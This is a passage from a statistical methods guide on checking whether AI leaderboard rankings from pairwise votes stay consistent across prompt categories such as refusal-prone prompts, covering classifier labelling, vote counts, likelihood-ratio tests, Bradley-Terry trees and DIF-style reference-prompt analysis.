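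GPT-4-turbo then labelled the same answers independently. Its agreement with the hand labels was about 0.67 on two standard measures that correct for chance and equal 1 for perfect agreement. Pasch re-examined 50 disagreements and upheld the hand label in 49, although the paper doesn't describe a blind or independent check. One of GPT-4-turbo's odder mistakes was classing "Yes, I can bench press 100 pounds" as a refusal.

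Pasch used 70% of the labelled prompts to train RoBERTa-Large, a language model suited to classifying text, and kept 20% for the final test. The classifier received the first 200 characters of each prompt together with the answer and chose the right class 88% of the time.

That accuracy may not carry over to ordinary battles, because the test answers came from the keyword search and contained far more refusals. If the classifier mistook 1% of the roughly 87,000 normal answers for ethical refusals, those errors would make up a third of the ethical refusals it reported. Refusals without any of the usual phrases were also rare in the training data, so anyone using the classifier on current models should first check a fresh sample by hand.

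The classifier is safe to use on the panel's answers because those answers don't affect the votes. The analyst can also use it to measure how often each model refuses within a category already defined from the prompts. However accurate the classifier is, the analyst shouldn't use it to choose which battles to include in a category or drop.

### Repeated prompts, filters and long conversations

Other steps in preparing the data, such as handling repeated prompts, can reintroduce the outcome. In May 2024, Li and colleagues limited each of the most common 0.1% of prompts, mostly greetings, to 25 copies, which removed 8.6% of votes. Arena's current rule removes some copies of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. Neither rule does much about a rare prompt that one person submits five times.

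Such repeats are common. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* compared the meaning of prompts in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day, and many of the repeats came from users trying one prompt on several pairs of models. Removing same-day repeats by the same user raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. A user who gets two refusals may well resubmit the prompt until a model complies, and the number of copies would then depend on how the models responded. Keeping only each user's first battle on a prompt avoids this.

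Arena also removes image requests sent to text models by mistake. In September 2025 it began removing users with anomalous voting patterns, and in January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently across all votes. Chiang and colleagues described an early method for detecting anomalous voters that compares a person's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models. If the current filter works similarly, it could flag someone who asks mainly refusal-prone questions just because the usual order of the models doesn't hold for those questions.

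If a site's moderation blocks a prompt before the models answer, there is no vote to analyse, and the results apply only to the prompts that got through. Many sensitive prompts did reach voters in Pasch's data, where 796 of the ethical refusals followed prompts that OpenAI's tool flagged. Any moderation filter should examine only the prompt, because one that also examined the answers would be more likely to remove a battle when a model complied with a harmful request than when both models refused.

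Long conversations are harder to handle because every prompt after the first may be a reaction to the answers. Pasch dropped them, which reduced the data from 57,477 battles to 49,938. But dropping them may also select on the outcome, because when one model refuses and the other answers well, the user has little reason to continue before voting. It is safer to label each battle by its first prompt, keep the long ones, and check whether the result changes without them.

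The first vote in each conversation is the best starting point for a category test, because earlier results can influence later battles. About 30% of the votes that LMArena studied in 2025 came after an earlier vote in the same conversation. In those later battles, two new models received the previous winner's answer as context. Including these votes lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models, which did better when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. Arena found a similar advantage in the battles it now draws from direct chats, and it corrects for cases where a model comes from the same developer as the earlier answers.

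### How many votes a category needs

Narrow categories soon run short of votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that SQL, a language for querying databases, accounted for 0.6% of the prompts submitted to Arena. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total, which Frick and colleagues round up to about a million.

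The shortage is worst for new models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. The table shows how many of those 1,000 votes would fall in each category, using shares from 2025. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, assuming that every vote is decisive and that the opponents are equally strong and have known scores.

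| Category | Share of prompts | Votes out of 1,000 | Margin in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL | 0.6% | 6 | Too few to estimate |
| Expert | 5.5% | 55 | ±92 |
| Math | 6.9% | 69 | ±82 |
| Coding | 25.8% | 258 | ±42 |
| Hard prompts | 37.3% | 373 | ±35 |

Ties make the real margins wider. At the same share, even Arena's full record of 9.2 million votes would contain only about 55,000 on SQL. If those were spread evenly over 427 models, each model would appear in about 260 votes and have a margin of about ±42 points, while first and tenth place on the overall leaderboard are 26 points apart.

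Halving a margin of error takes four times as many votes, so merging related categories is often the only practical way to narrow it. For instance, SQL prompts could go in the same category as other database questions. The merged category should still make sense as one kind of task, because if it mixes different tasks, a model's advantage on one can cancel its disadvantage on another.

### Fix the categories before looking at the results

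There are many possible labellers, thresholds and filters, so an analyst who sees the rankings first may pick the combination with the most striking gap, even unintentionally. The category definitions should therefore be final before anyone calculates scores by category. A written plan should include the labeller's instructions and version, the panel's members, the refusal threshold, and the rules for repeats and follow-up votes.

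Saving the labels themselves also helps. In October 2025, Arena tightened its coding rule to exclude text that only looked like code, and it applied the change to old votes too. The correction was reasonable, but anyone who repeated an earlier analysis of the coding category would have used a different set of battles. If a definition needs more work, the analyst can refine it on votes from one period and run the test on votes from a later one.

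## Test whether models keep their order and spacing across categories

Once the categories are final, the analyst can test whether the AI models keep the same order and spacing in all of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the votes three times: with one score per model, then with a slope added for each category, and then with separate scores in every category.
2. Use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether each increase in flexibility improves the fit by more than chance would.
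3. Check whether it also improves predictions of votes that the fit didn't include.
4. If separate scores do better, work out which models gain or lose, and in which categories.

### Fit three versions of the formula

The three fits match the three hypotheses about a category: the same trait and slope, the same trait with a different slope, and a second trait. They are nested, meaning each is a special case of the next. The table shows how many numbers each fit estimates for 20 models and 5 categories.

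| Fit | Log-odds that A beats B in category c | Free parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common scores | s_A − s_B | 19 |
| Common scores with a slope per category | a_c(s_A − s_B) | 23 |
| Separate scores per category | s_A,c − s_B,c | 95 |

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the analyst sets one model's score to zero, which leaves 19 scores to estimate. Doubling every slope and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the analyst also sets one category's slope to 1, which leaves four slopes to estimate. Fitting separate scores for each category instead takes 19 parameters in each of the five categories.

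A more flexible fit always makes the recorded votes at least as probable, even if its extra parameters capture only noise. The likelihood-ratio test allows for this. Its statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a fit gives to all the votes together. If the extra parameters capture only noise, the statistic averages about 1 per parameter. For the four slopes, it would exceed 9.5 by chance only 5% of the time. The equivalent threshold is 92.8 for the 72 parameters that separate scores add to the slopes.

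In a large dataset, a difference can pass this test and still be too small to matter. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government, to test whether features such as bold text and headings affect votes differently in combination. Adding ten parameters for these combinations gave a test statistic of 60.6, far beyond chance, but the new fit didn't predict the winner correctly any more often. Counting correct predictions can miss improvements, though, because raising a model's predicted chance of winning from 55% to 65% doesn't change the predicted winner.

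Log loss is more sensitive. It is the average, over all votes, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the fit gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693. The analyst should compute it on votes held out of the fit and keep all of one person's votes on the same side of the split.

Separate scores for each category can pass the likelihood-ratio test without improving predictions of held-out votes. For example, if they produce a statistic of 120 for their 72 extra parameters, chance would produce a value that high about 3 times in 10,000, so some differences between categories are probably real. But each extra parameter adds estimation error, and as a rule of thumb the statistic has to rise by about 2 per parameter, or 144 here, before predictions of new votes improve. A fit with fewer parameters would be the better choice. If the written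 plan names one suspect category, for instance, the analyst can fit separate scores for that category alone, which takes 38 parameters in total.

Results from Arena show that a few well-chosen parameters can improve a fit. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes with slopes that depended on how closely two models were related, rather than on the prompt. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores implied. A correction with six extra parameters, which also allowed related models to tie more often, reduced held-out log loss by about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better. Other formulas with hundreds of parameters gained at most about a fifth as much, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of models missing from the fit.

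The improvement was 0.1% across all votes, but about seven times larger for votes between related models. An average over all votes can hide a large error in a small group, so the analyst should also report log loss for each category.

### A worked example with two models

Suppose models A and B meet in 3,000 battles on ordinary prompts and 300 on refusal-prone ones, and every vote is decisive.

| Battles | A's wins | B's wins | A's win rate | Log-odds | A's lead in Elo points |
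| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1,650 | 1,350 | 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| Refusal-prone | 90 | 210 | 30% | −0.85 | −147 |
| All | 1,740 | 1,560 | 53% | 0.11 | 19 |

Refusal-prone prompts make up 9% of the battles, but they cut A's lead from 35 points to 19. B would lead if they made up a large enough share.

The log-odds in the two categories differ by 1.05. The standard error of that difference depends on the four counts of wins:

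√(1/1,650 + 1/1,350 + 1/90 + 1/210) = 0.13

The difference is about 8 standard errors (z ≈ 8), and chance almost never produces one larger than 4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 300 refusal-prone battles, so collecting more ordinary votes would hardly reduce it.

If new battles split in the same proportions, common scores would predict votes on ordinary prompts almost as well as separate scores, with a log loss of 0.689 compared with 0.688. On refusal-prone prompts, the log loss would be 0.716 for common scores and 0.611 for separate scores. Common scores would do worse there than a coin toss, which has a log loss of 0.693, because they favour A in a category that A usually loses.

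### Why a reliable reversal rules out a change of slope

A positive slope can stretch or shrink A's lead but can't turn it into a deficit. Getting from 0.20 to −0.85 would take a slope of about −4.2, which would mean that voters on refusal-prone prompts strongly prefer the worse answer. The analyst should restrict slopes to positive values. Otherwise, with only two models, the second fit would match both results perfectly and appear to explain the reversal.

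The reversal is reliable only if the lead in each category is clearly different from zero. If A had won only 1,530 of the 3,000 ordinary battles, its lead would be about one standard error from zero. B might then actually be slightly ahead on ordinary prompts, and a steep slope could turn that small lead into a large one on refusal-prone prompts. In the example, A's wins are 5.5 standard errors above an even split on ordinary prompts and 6.9 below it on refusal-prone ones. The 95% confidence intervals put A 22 to 47 points ahead in the ordinary category and 104 to 190 points behind in the other, so no positive slope can fit both.

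Most second traits won't produce such a clear reversal. If A led by 35 points on ordinary prompts and by 5 on refusal-prone ones, only other models' gaps could show whether a slope or a second trait caused the narrower lead. Comparing the second and third fits uses those gaps.

### Find which models gain or lose

If separate scores perform better, the next step is to inspect the model-by-category effects. Bakshi and colleagues do this with standardized residuals. They add up a model's wins in a category, subtract the number that the common scores predict, and divide by the standard deviation expected from chance.

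In the example, the common scores give A a 52.7% chance of winning each battle. That predicts 158 wins on refusal-prone prompts, but A won 90, for a residual of −7.9. On ordinary prompts A won 1,650 battles against a predicted 1,582, for a residual of +2.5. A beat the second prediction because the refusal-prone votes lowered its common score, not because it has a special talent for ordinary prompts. One distorting category can make others look unusual, so the choice of reference prompts affects which effects an analyst sees.

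Residuals show how sure the analyst can be of an effect and separate scores show its size, but separate scores can be very inaccurate in narrow categories. For example, a model that wins all six of its SQL battles would get an infinite SQL score if its opponents' scores were finite. To prevent this, Bakshi and colleagues give each model a common score plus an adjustment u for each topic, and subtract from the log-likelihood a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared adjustments. A few votes then barely move an adjustment from zero, but thousands can move it far.

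They also sorted prompts from 2025 into 20 topics and found that versions of the same model tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same topics. The correlation between their residuals was 0.34 higher than for unrelated models. An analyst who finds ten models doing worse than expected in a category should therefore check how many developers they come from, because ten versions of one model are much weaker evidence of a general pattern than ten unrelated models.

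### Correlate category scores and correct for noise

When there are many models, the correlation between their scores in two categories is a convenient summary. But noise in the scores lowers it, so a modest correlation doesn't prove that the categories measure different traits. The standard correction is:

true correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(reliability in category 1 × reliability in category 2)

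Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated scores that reflects real differences between models. It equals 1 minus the average squared standard error divided by the variance of the estimated scores. Suppose the scores of 20 models have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points in both categories. If the typical standard error is 22 points on ordinary prompts and 55 on refusal-prone ones, the reliabilities are about 0.95 and 0.70. An observed correlation of 0.80 then becomes:

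0.80 / √(0.95 × 0.70) = 0.98

The apparently substantial disagreement between the categories could be almost entirely noise. Correcting for noise matters most for small categories. Bakshi and colleagues estimated the gaps between related models from the many votes comparing each with unrelated models. The reliabilities were 0.99 and 1.00, so noise hardly mattered.

The corrected correlation is uncertain. For 20 models, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.55 to 0.92. Dividing both limits by the same factor gives a range from 0.68 to above 1, the maximum for a true correlation. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two categories are independent, which is false if the categories share battles.

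Models' scores can differ meaningfully between two categories even when the true correlation is 0.98. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a typical model's score in one category would still be about 20 points away from what the other category predicts, which is most of the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's leaderboard. Zilinskas and colleagues give a real example, although they compared rankings with and without an adjustment for formatting, not rankings by category. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985, yet one Mistral model fell from 3rd place to 24th.

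Correlation also can't detect a change of slope, because multiplying every score in a category by two leaves the correlation unchanged. It is best used as a descriptive supplement to the three fits.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

Readers of a leaderboard mostly look at ranks, which are harder to estimate than scores because a tiny change in score can swap two models that are nearly tied. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) presents a method for calculating which ranks are plausible for a given type of prompt.

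Their formula lets a model's score depend on a list of prompt features, x:

score of model i on prompt x = β₀ᵢ + x₁βᵢ₁ + x₂βᵢ₂ + …

Here β₀ᵢ is the model's score when every feature is zero, and each other β is the amount one feature changes that score. If x₁ is 1 for coding prompts and 0 for all others, βᵢ₁ is the effect of coding prompts on the model's score. A prompt can have several tags, and their effects add up. If the categories don't overlap and each one except a baseline has its own feature, the formula is equivalent to giving the model a separate score for each category.

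To turn scores into ranks, Avelar Menendez and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the score gap between each relevant pair of models. They widen the intervals so that all of them are correct at once with 95% confidence. The order of two models is settled only if the interval for their gap excludes zero. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models reliably above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number reliably below it. In a field of ten, a model with two reliably above it and three reliably below could rank anywhere from 3rd to 7th.

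They applied the method to ten models in a public release of about 140,000 Arena votes from 2025, leaving out ties. The release has ten tags, including code, math and creative writing. The table shows the estimated ranks of two models, with plausible ranges in parentheses.

| Type of prompt | Qwen-Max | Grok-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code tag only | 1 (1–4) | 5 (3–8) |
| Creativity tag only | 4 (2–9) | 1 (1–2) |
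| Complex coding, with six tags | 2 (1–3) | 10 (10) |
| Creative task, with several tags | 9 (4–10) | 1 (1) |

In the last two rows, Qwen-Max is reliably above Grok-4 on complex coding and reliably below it on creative tasks. A change of slope couldn't reverse their order, so this is good evidence that one score per model isn't enough. Most of the other differences were less clear. On problem-solving prompts, for instance, eight of the ten models could plausibly have ranked first.

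The last two rows add up several estimated effects, so they are right only if having one tag doesn't change the effect of another. Each range has 95% confidence on its own, for one model and one type of prompt, so a few of the 100 single-tag ranges probably miss the true rank. The analysis also treats comparisons from the same long conversation as independent. The study was designed to measure uncertainty rather than predict votes, so it doesn't show whether category effects improve predictions.

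Features measured on a continuous scale, such as prompt length, can produce misleading rankings. In the same study, Avelar Menendez and colleagues used an older set of about 55,000 votes and let each model's score rise or fall in a straight line with the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Vicuna-7b, a small early model, was reliably last of five on the shortest prompts. But its fitted line put it first on prompts longer than 455 tokens, even those too long for it to read. The problem showed in the confidence intervals, which were so wide beyond 1,127 tokens that every model could plausibly have held any rank from first to fifth.

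### Search for categories with Bradley-Terry trees

All of these methods need categories that someone has already chosen. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, describe a way to look for groups in which the scores change. The result is a Bradley-Terry tree, which a computer grows in four steps:

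1. Fit one set of scores to all the votes.
2. For each available feature, test whether the scores are stable across its values.
3. If they aren't, split the votes on the feature with the strongest evidence of instability.
4. Repeat within each part until no feature shows a significant change or the parts become too small.

The stability test needs only the original fit. For every vote, it subtracts the predicted chance of a win from the actual result. In the example with A and B, each win for A counts as +0.47 and each loss as −0.53. The fit makes these deviations add up to zero over all 3,300 battles. If the scores were stable, the deviations would also add up to roughly zero within each category. Instead, they total +68 on ordinary prompts and −68 on refusal-prone ones.

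The test combines such totals for all models and categories. In effect, it compares a fit with common scores to one with separate scores for each category, without computing the second fit. With 20 models and 5 categories, separate scores need 5 × 19 = 95 parameters and common scores need 19, so the test has 76 degrees of freedom.

For a numerical feature, the computer sorts the votes by that feature and keeps a running total of the deviations. The total climbs or falls steadily while a model does better or worse than predicted, and changes direction when the model switches from one to the other. If the test is significant, the computer tries every possible cutoff and keeps the one that makes the votes most probable. An analyst could apply this to the share of panel models that refuse each prompt, to see whether the ranking changes at 10% or at 50%.

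Strobl and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey in which 303 business students in Vienna compared six European universities. London was the favourite overall. The tree first split students by whether they had good Italian, then by Spanish, French and field of study, which produced five groups. Commerce students with good French but poor Italian preferred Paris. Students with good Italian and Spanish strongly preferred Barcelona, but there were only eight of them, so this result is uncertain.

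The method can also divide tasks, although their examples divide people. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) compared 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets and used trees to predict which algorithms would do best on a new kind of dataset. The software described in *Recursive Partitioning Based on Psychometric Models* offers Bradley-Terry trees alongside Rasch trees, which test exam questions for DIF in the same way.

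A split doesn't show why the scores changed. Either a different slope or a second trait can cause one, so the analyst still has to compare the three fits across the resulting groups. The feature in the split may also be a proxy for the real cause, as when a tree splits on language because people ask about different subjects in different languages. With millions of votes, a tree will keep finding tiny differences. For very large samples, Strobl and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level than the usual 5%. Because the computer chooses the splits using the votes, the analyst should confirm them on votes from another period.

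### Look for a few shared traits

Factor models fill the wide gap between the slope fit, with 23 parameters, and separate scores, with 95. They assume that a few traits explain the scores in every category. With two traits, a model's score in category c is:

s_A,c = w_c1 × trait 1 of A + w_c2 × trait 2 of A

The weights w describe how much each trait matters in the category. With one trait, the model is the same as the slope fit. For 20 models and 5 categories, fitting two traits requires 44 parameters, and fitting three requires 63. If two traits predict held-out votes as well as separate scores for each category do, the categories probably share one extra trait, such as willingness to answer, instead of each having its own peculiarities.

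The calculation doesn't determine what the two traits represent. Many pairs of traits fit the votes equally well, because the analyst can mix the two and adjust the weights without changing any score. The analyst needs outside evidence, such as each model's refusal rate on a separate set of prompts, to argue that one trait is willingness to answer.

This test depends heavily on category labels. Ameli and colleagues fitted a related factor model to Arena votes without prompt categories, estimating which models' performances rise and fall together. They point out that many patterns of shared variation fit the votes equally well. When Bakshi and colleagues tested this approach on held-out votes, it did almost no better than plain Bradley-Terry until they added information about which models were related.

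Benchmark results can also provide outside evidence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduces many AI benchmarks to a few underlying skills and compares them with Arena's overall scores. Adding up a model's skills predicted its Arena score well, but the score reflected only some of them. Voters consistently rewarded general comprehension and confident recall more than other skills.

### Allow for many tests

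Twenty models and five categories produce 100 model-by-category effects. If none were real, about five would still look significant at the 5% level. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) uses such tests, comparing each model's win rate in a category with its win rate in all other categories. Comparing every pair of models produces more false positives. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and checking each pair in four categories against a fifth takes 760 tests, of which about 38 would be significant by chance.

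The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 760 tests, an effect must exceed about 4 standard errors. The difference of 8 between A and B would pass even if an analyst had picked that pair because it was the most striking.

Bonferroni can miss many real effects, so Zilinskas and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the effects it flags. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 100 tests, the thresholds are 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the next, and so on up to 0.05. The procedure flags every effect up to the last one that meets its threshold. When Zilinskas and colleagues tested ten formatting combinations, at least two had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, but none remained significant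 after the correction.

An analyst can also reduce false alarms by running the overall likelihood-ratio test first and looking at individual effects only if the result is significant. The correction is still necessary, because a significant overall result doesn't show which effects caused it.

### Allow for repeated votes by one user

The standard error of 0.13 in the worked example assumes 3,300 independent votes. If one person cast many of them, they contain less information. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance:

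design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × intraclass correlation

Here a cluster is one person's votes. The intraclass correlation measures how alike those votes are, from 0 if they are no more alike than votes from different people to 1 if they are identical. If each person casts five votes and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the standard error grows by 18%. The difference between A and B then falls from 8 standard errors to just under 7.

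The average number of votes per person understates the design effect when a few people vote far more than others. Suppose 240 of the 300 refusal-prone votes come from people who voted once, and one person cast the other 60. The average is only 1.2 votes per person, but the design effect depends on the cluster size averaged over votes, which is (240 × 1 + 60 × 60) / 300 = 12.8. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect on those votes is 4.5 instead of 1.1, and the difference between A and B falls to about 4 standard errors.

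If the data include voter identifiers, the analyst can use a cluster bootstrap instead of the formula. The bootstrap draws voters at random with replacement, keeps all of each voter's votes together, and refits the scores. It repeats this thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the results gives the standard error.

Two studies show that what you draw affects how certain the results appear. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four AI models using 1,200 comparisons of research proposals, in 200 groups of six that share the same background literature. Drawing whole groups instead of single comparisons made the confidence intervals 11–27% wider but never changed the ranking. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people judged pairs of AI-written stories. In 12 of 18 sets of results, votes varied more between readers than between story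 pairs, so drawing only story pairs overstated the certainty.

Many datasets don't identify voters. Arena's log for 2023 and 2024 has coded identifiers, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data behind its analysis have none and that one person may have voted several times. Zilinskas and colleagues faced the same limitation and caution that sampling whole weeks of votes isn't a substitute for sampling users.

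A partial remedy is to measure how much more the votes vary than independent votes would, then divide the test statistic by that factor. Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times the expected variation in the log for 2023 and 2024. Dividing their likelihood-ratio statistic of 177.6 by 1.71 left 104, still far more than chance would explain with three extra parameters. Because this adjustment uses one average for the whole dataset, it can miss the effect of a single prolific voter in a small category.

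The analyst can also work out how much clustering it would take to make a result statistically insignificant. The difference between A and B would fall below the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors if the design effect were above about 17. At that level, the 300 refusal-prone votes would be equivalent to about 18 independent votes.

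## Rule out false alarms and choose the reference prompts

A test that detects disagreement between two categories can't show which one measures helpfulness. In the worked example, model A won 55% of 3,000 battles on ordinary prompts and 30% of 300 battles on refusal-prone ones. The refusal-prone prompts looked like the exception partly because there were far fewer of them. The table shows the result of swapping the category sizes while keeping A's win rate in each category the same.

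| Battles | A's win rate predicted by common scores | Ordinary prompts, where A wins 55% | Refusal-prone prompts, where A wins 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 ordinary, 300 refusal-prone | 53% | 2 points above the prediction | 23 points below |
| 300 ordinary, 3,000 refusal-prone | 32% | 23 points above the prediction | 2 points below |

The difference is about 8 standard errors in both rows. But an analyst looking for the category that fits badly would pick the refusal-prone prompts in the first row and the ordinary prompts in the second. More votes wouldn't settle which prompts to use as the reference, because that depends on what the leaderboard should measure.

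### Measure each category against reference prompts

The usual solution is to choose reference prompts that the analyst assumes measure the intended trait. Exam designers call the equivalent questions "anchors". The analyst estimates the models' scores from the reference prompts alone, then compares every other category with those scores.

If the ordinary prompts are the reference, A leads B by 35 Elo points, and the refusal-prone prompts shift the gap by 182 points in B's favor. If the refusal-prone prompts are the reference, A trails B by 147 points, and the ordinary prompts shift the gap by 182 points in A's favor. The votes fit both descriptions equally well, so the choice of reference determines whether the refusal-prone prompts appear to penalize A or the ordinary prompts appear to favor it.

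Good reference prompts clearly belong to the intended trait and don't depend on the suspected second one. For a study of refusals, they could be prompts from several subjects that no model on the fixed panel refuses. The reference set also has to be large, because any error in its scores affects every comparison. If the gap between A and B has a standard error of 10 points on the reference prompts and 20 points in another category, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 22.

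### Drop flagged prompts, refit and test again

An analyst who isn't sure which categories are sound can start with all of them, then use purification to remove the false alarms that one unusual category causes in the others. Gregory Candell and Fritz Drasgow published an iterative procedure of this kind for exam questions in 1988. For a leaderboard, it could work like this:

1. Fit one score per model to all the categories.
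2. Find the category that departs most from those scores. If chance can't explain the departure, drop the category from the reference set.
3. Refit the scores without it and test every category again, including those dropped earlier.
4. Repeat until the reference set stops changing.

The table shows one round for two models and five equal-sized categories. Suppose that, with this many votes, any departure of more than 30 points is significant.

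| Category | A's lead in Elo points | Departure from the common lead of 8 | Departure after dropping medical prompts, when the common lead is 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 40 | +32 | +5 |
| Coding | 40 | +32 | +5 |
| Math | 30 | +22 | −5 |
| Travel | 30 | +22 | −5 |
| Medical | −100 | −108 | −135 |

At first, three of the five categories look unusual (medical, writing and coding). After the analyst drops the medical prompts, the writing and coding flags disappear and the medical category stands out more. Dropping all three at once would have removed two sound categories, so the procedure removes the worst category first and lets dropped categories return.

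Purification works only if most of the votes it starts with measure the intended trait. Suppose A leads by 40 points on writing and coding but trails by 60 on medical, legal and security prompts, where it often refuses. If the categories are of equal size, A trails by about 20 points overall. Writing and coding differ from that average by 60 points and the other three by only 40, so the procedure drops writing, then coding, and leaves only refusal-prone prompts in the reference set. Purification finds the largest group of categories that agree, but their agreement doesn't prove that they measure helpfulness.

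Choosing the first reference set therefore remains a judgement, as Shealy and Stout conceded for exams. An analyst can at least explain the choice in the written plan and repeat the analysis with a second defensible set. If medical prompts stand out against both writing and travel prompts, the finding doesn't depend on either set alone, but if they stand out against only one, readers need to know which one.

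### A flagged category may still belong in the ranking

A category can be unusual because it measures a legitimate but small part of the intended trait. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) reports signs of this in exams. Maeda and Lu had 42,180 English and math questions from US state exams for grades 3 to 11, each with DIF measurements for up to eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, or English learners and other pupils. They trained a language model to predict a question's DIF from its text, then calculated how much each word contributed to the prediction.

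The predictions explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and white pupils, for whom there was the least data. Some of the influential words, such as "a" and "for", were probably noise. Many others, such as "summarize", "multiplication" and "equation", came from the subject being tested. Maeda and Lu concluded that much of the DIF reflects minor subtopics that the exam covers on purpose. Exam boards had already screened the questions for unfair content, so there may have been little left to find.

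Words that favoured girls tended to appear in writing questions. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. The boys would then have to do better on the rest of the exam, but their advantage would be spread over more questions, so only the writing questions would show DIF. For example, suppose writing makes up a fifth of an exam, and girls are 10 percentage points more likely to answer a writing question correctly than boys with the same total. Boys then need an advantage of only 2.5 points on each of the other questions to match the girls' total, which is easy to miss. If writing made up four-fifths of the exam, the other questions would show the larger gap. Maeda and Lu did not test this explanation directly, and they caution that removing a word linked to DIF may not remove the DIF.

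Medical prompts could stand out on a leaderboard for the same reason. If the leaderboard should count good medical advice as part of helpfulness, removing those prompts would narrow what the ranking measures without correcting a distortion.

### Compare the result with random subsets

Dropping any category changes a ranking a little, because scores based on fewer votes are noisier. To find out how much of the change is noise, the analyst can drop the same number of battles at random from the full set, many times. In the worked example, dropping the 300 refusal-prone battles raises A's lead from 19 points to 35. Dropping 300 of the 3,300 battles at random would change the lead by less than 4 points about 95% of the time, so the loss of votes can't explain the 16-point rise.

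With many models, the random battles should match the dropped ones in everything but the prompt, including the pairs of models, the number of battles per pair, and the period they come from. Otherwise the control might remove many votes on popular models while dropping the category removes votes on obscure ones, and the two rankings would differ for that reason alone.

Zheng and Yang (2026) used matched controls of this kind in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They asked whether nearly tied models from different families would keep their order if a benchmark contained only questions with little DIF between families. They studied five benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong instead of using votes. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro test knowledge of many subjects, BIG-Bench Hard tests reasoning, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense.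 Zheng and Yang drew on an existing collection of answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each benchmark, and used models from five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

Their formula for DIF adds three terms:

log-odds that a model answers a question correctly = the model's ability on that question + the question's easiness + the family's effect on that question

The ability term allows for many different skills, and Zheng and Yang estimated it without telling the program which family each model belonged to. The family effect is whatever difference between families remains. A question's DIF is the gap between the family it favours most and the family it favours least. The study then had five steps:

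1. Divide the accounts that uploaded the models into two halves, so that no uploader's models are in both.
2. In one half, estimate the DIF of every question and keep the 50% with the least. Do this three times, each time measuring ability only with the questions kept in the round before.
3. Select the questions separately within groups that have the same subject and similar easiness, and weight them so that each group counts as much as it did in the full benchmark.
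4. Score the models in the other half on the selected questions. Then swap the halves and repeat.
5. Score the same models on 1,000 random subsets with equally many questions from each group.

The separate halves keep a lucky answer from affecting both the choice of questions and the ranking. For the ranking, Zheng and Yang kept one model per uploader in each family, which left 204 to 673 models per benchmark. They counted two models as nearly tied if their scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other. The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's tau, roughly the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse.

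| Benchmark | Rank correlation with full benchmark | Nearly tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on a typical random subset | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
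| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

The overall order was mostly stable, with only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs from different families reversing. But among the nearly tied pairs, 31–47% reversed in four of the five benchmarks, and in those four none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many. On MMLU-Pro the rate was close to 50%, so a lead of less than one point on the full benchmark barely predicted which model would do better on the low-DIF questions. Even among all MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 24% reversed, compared with 4.5% on the random subsets.

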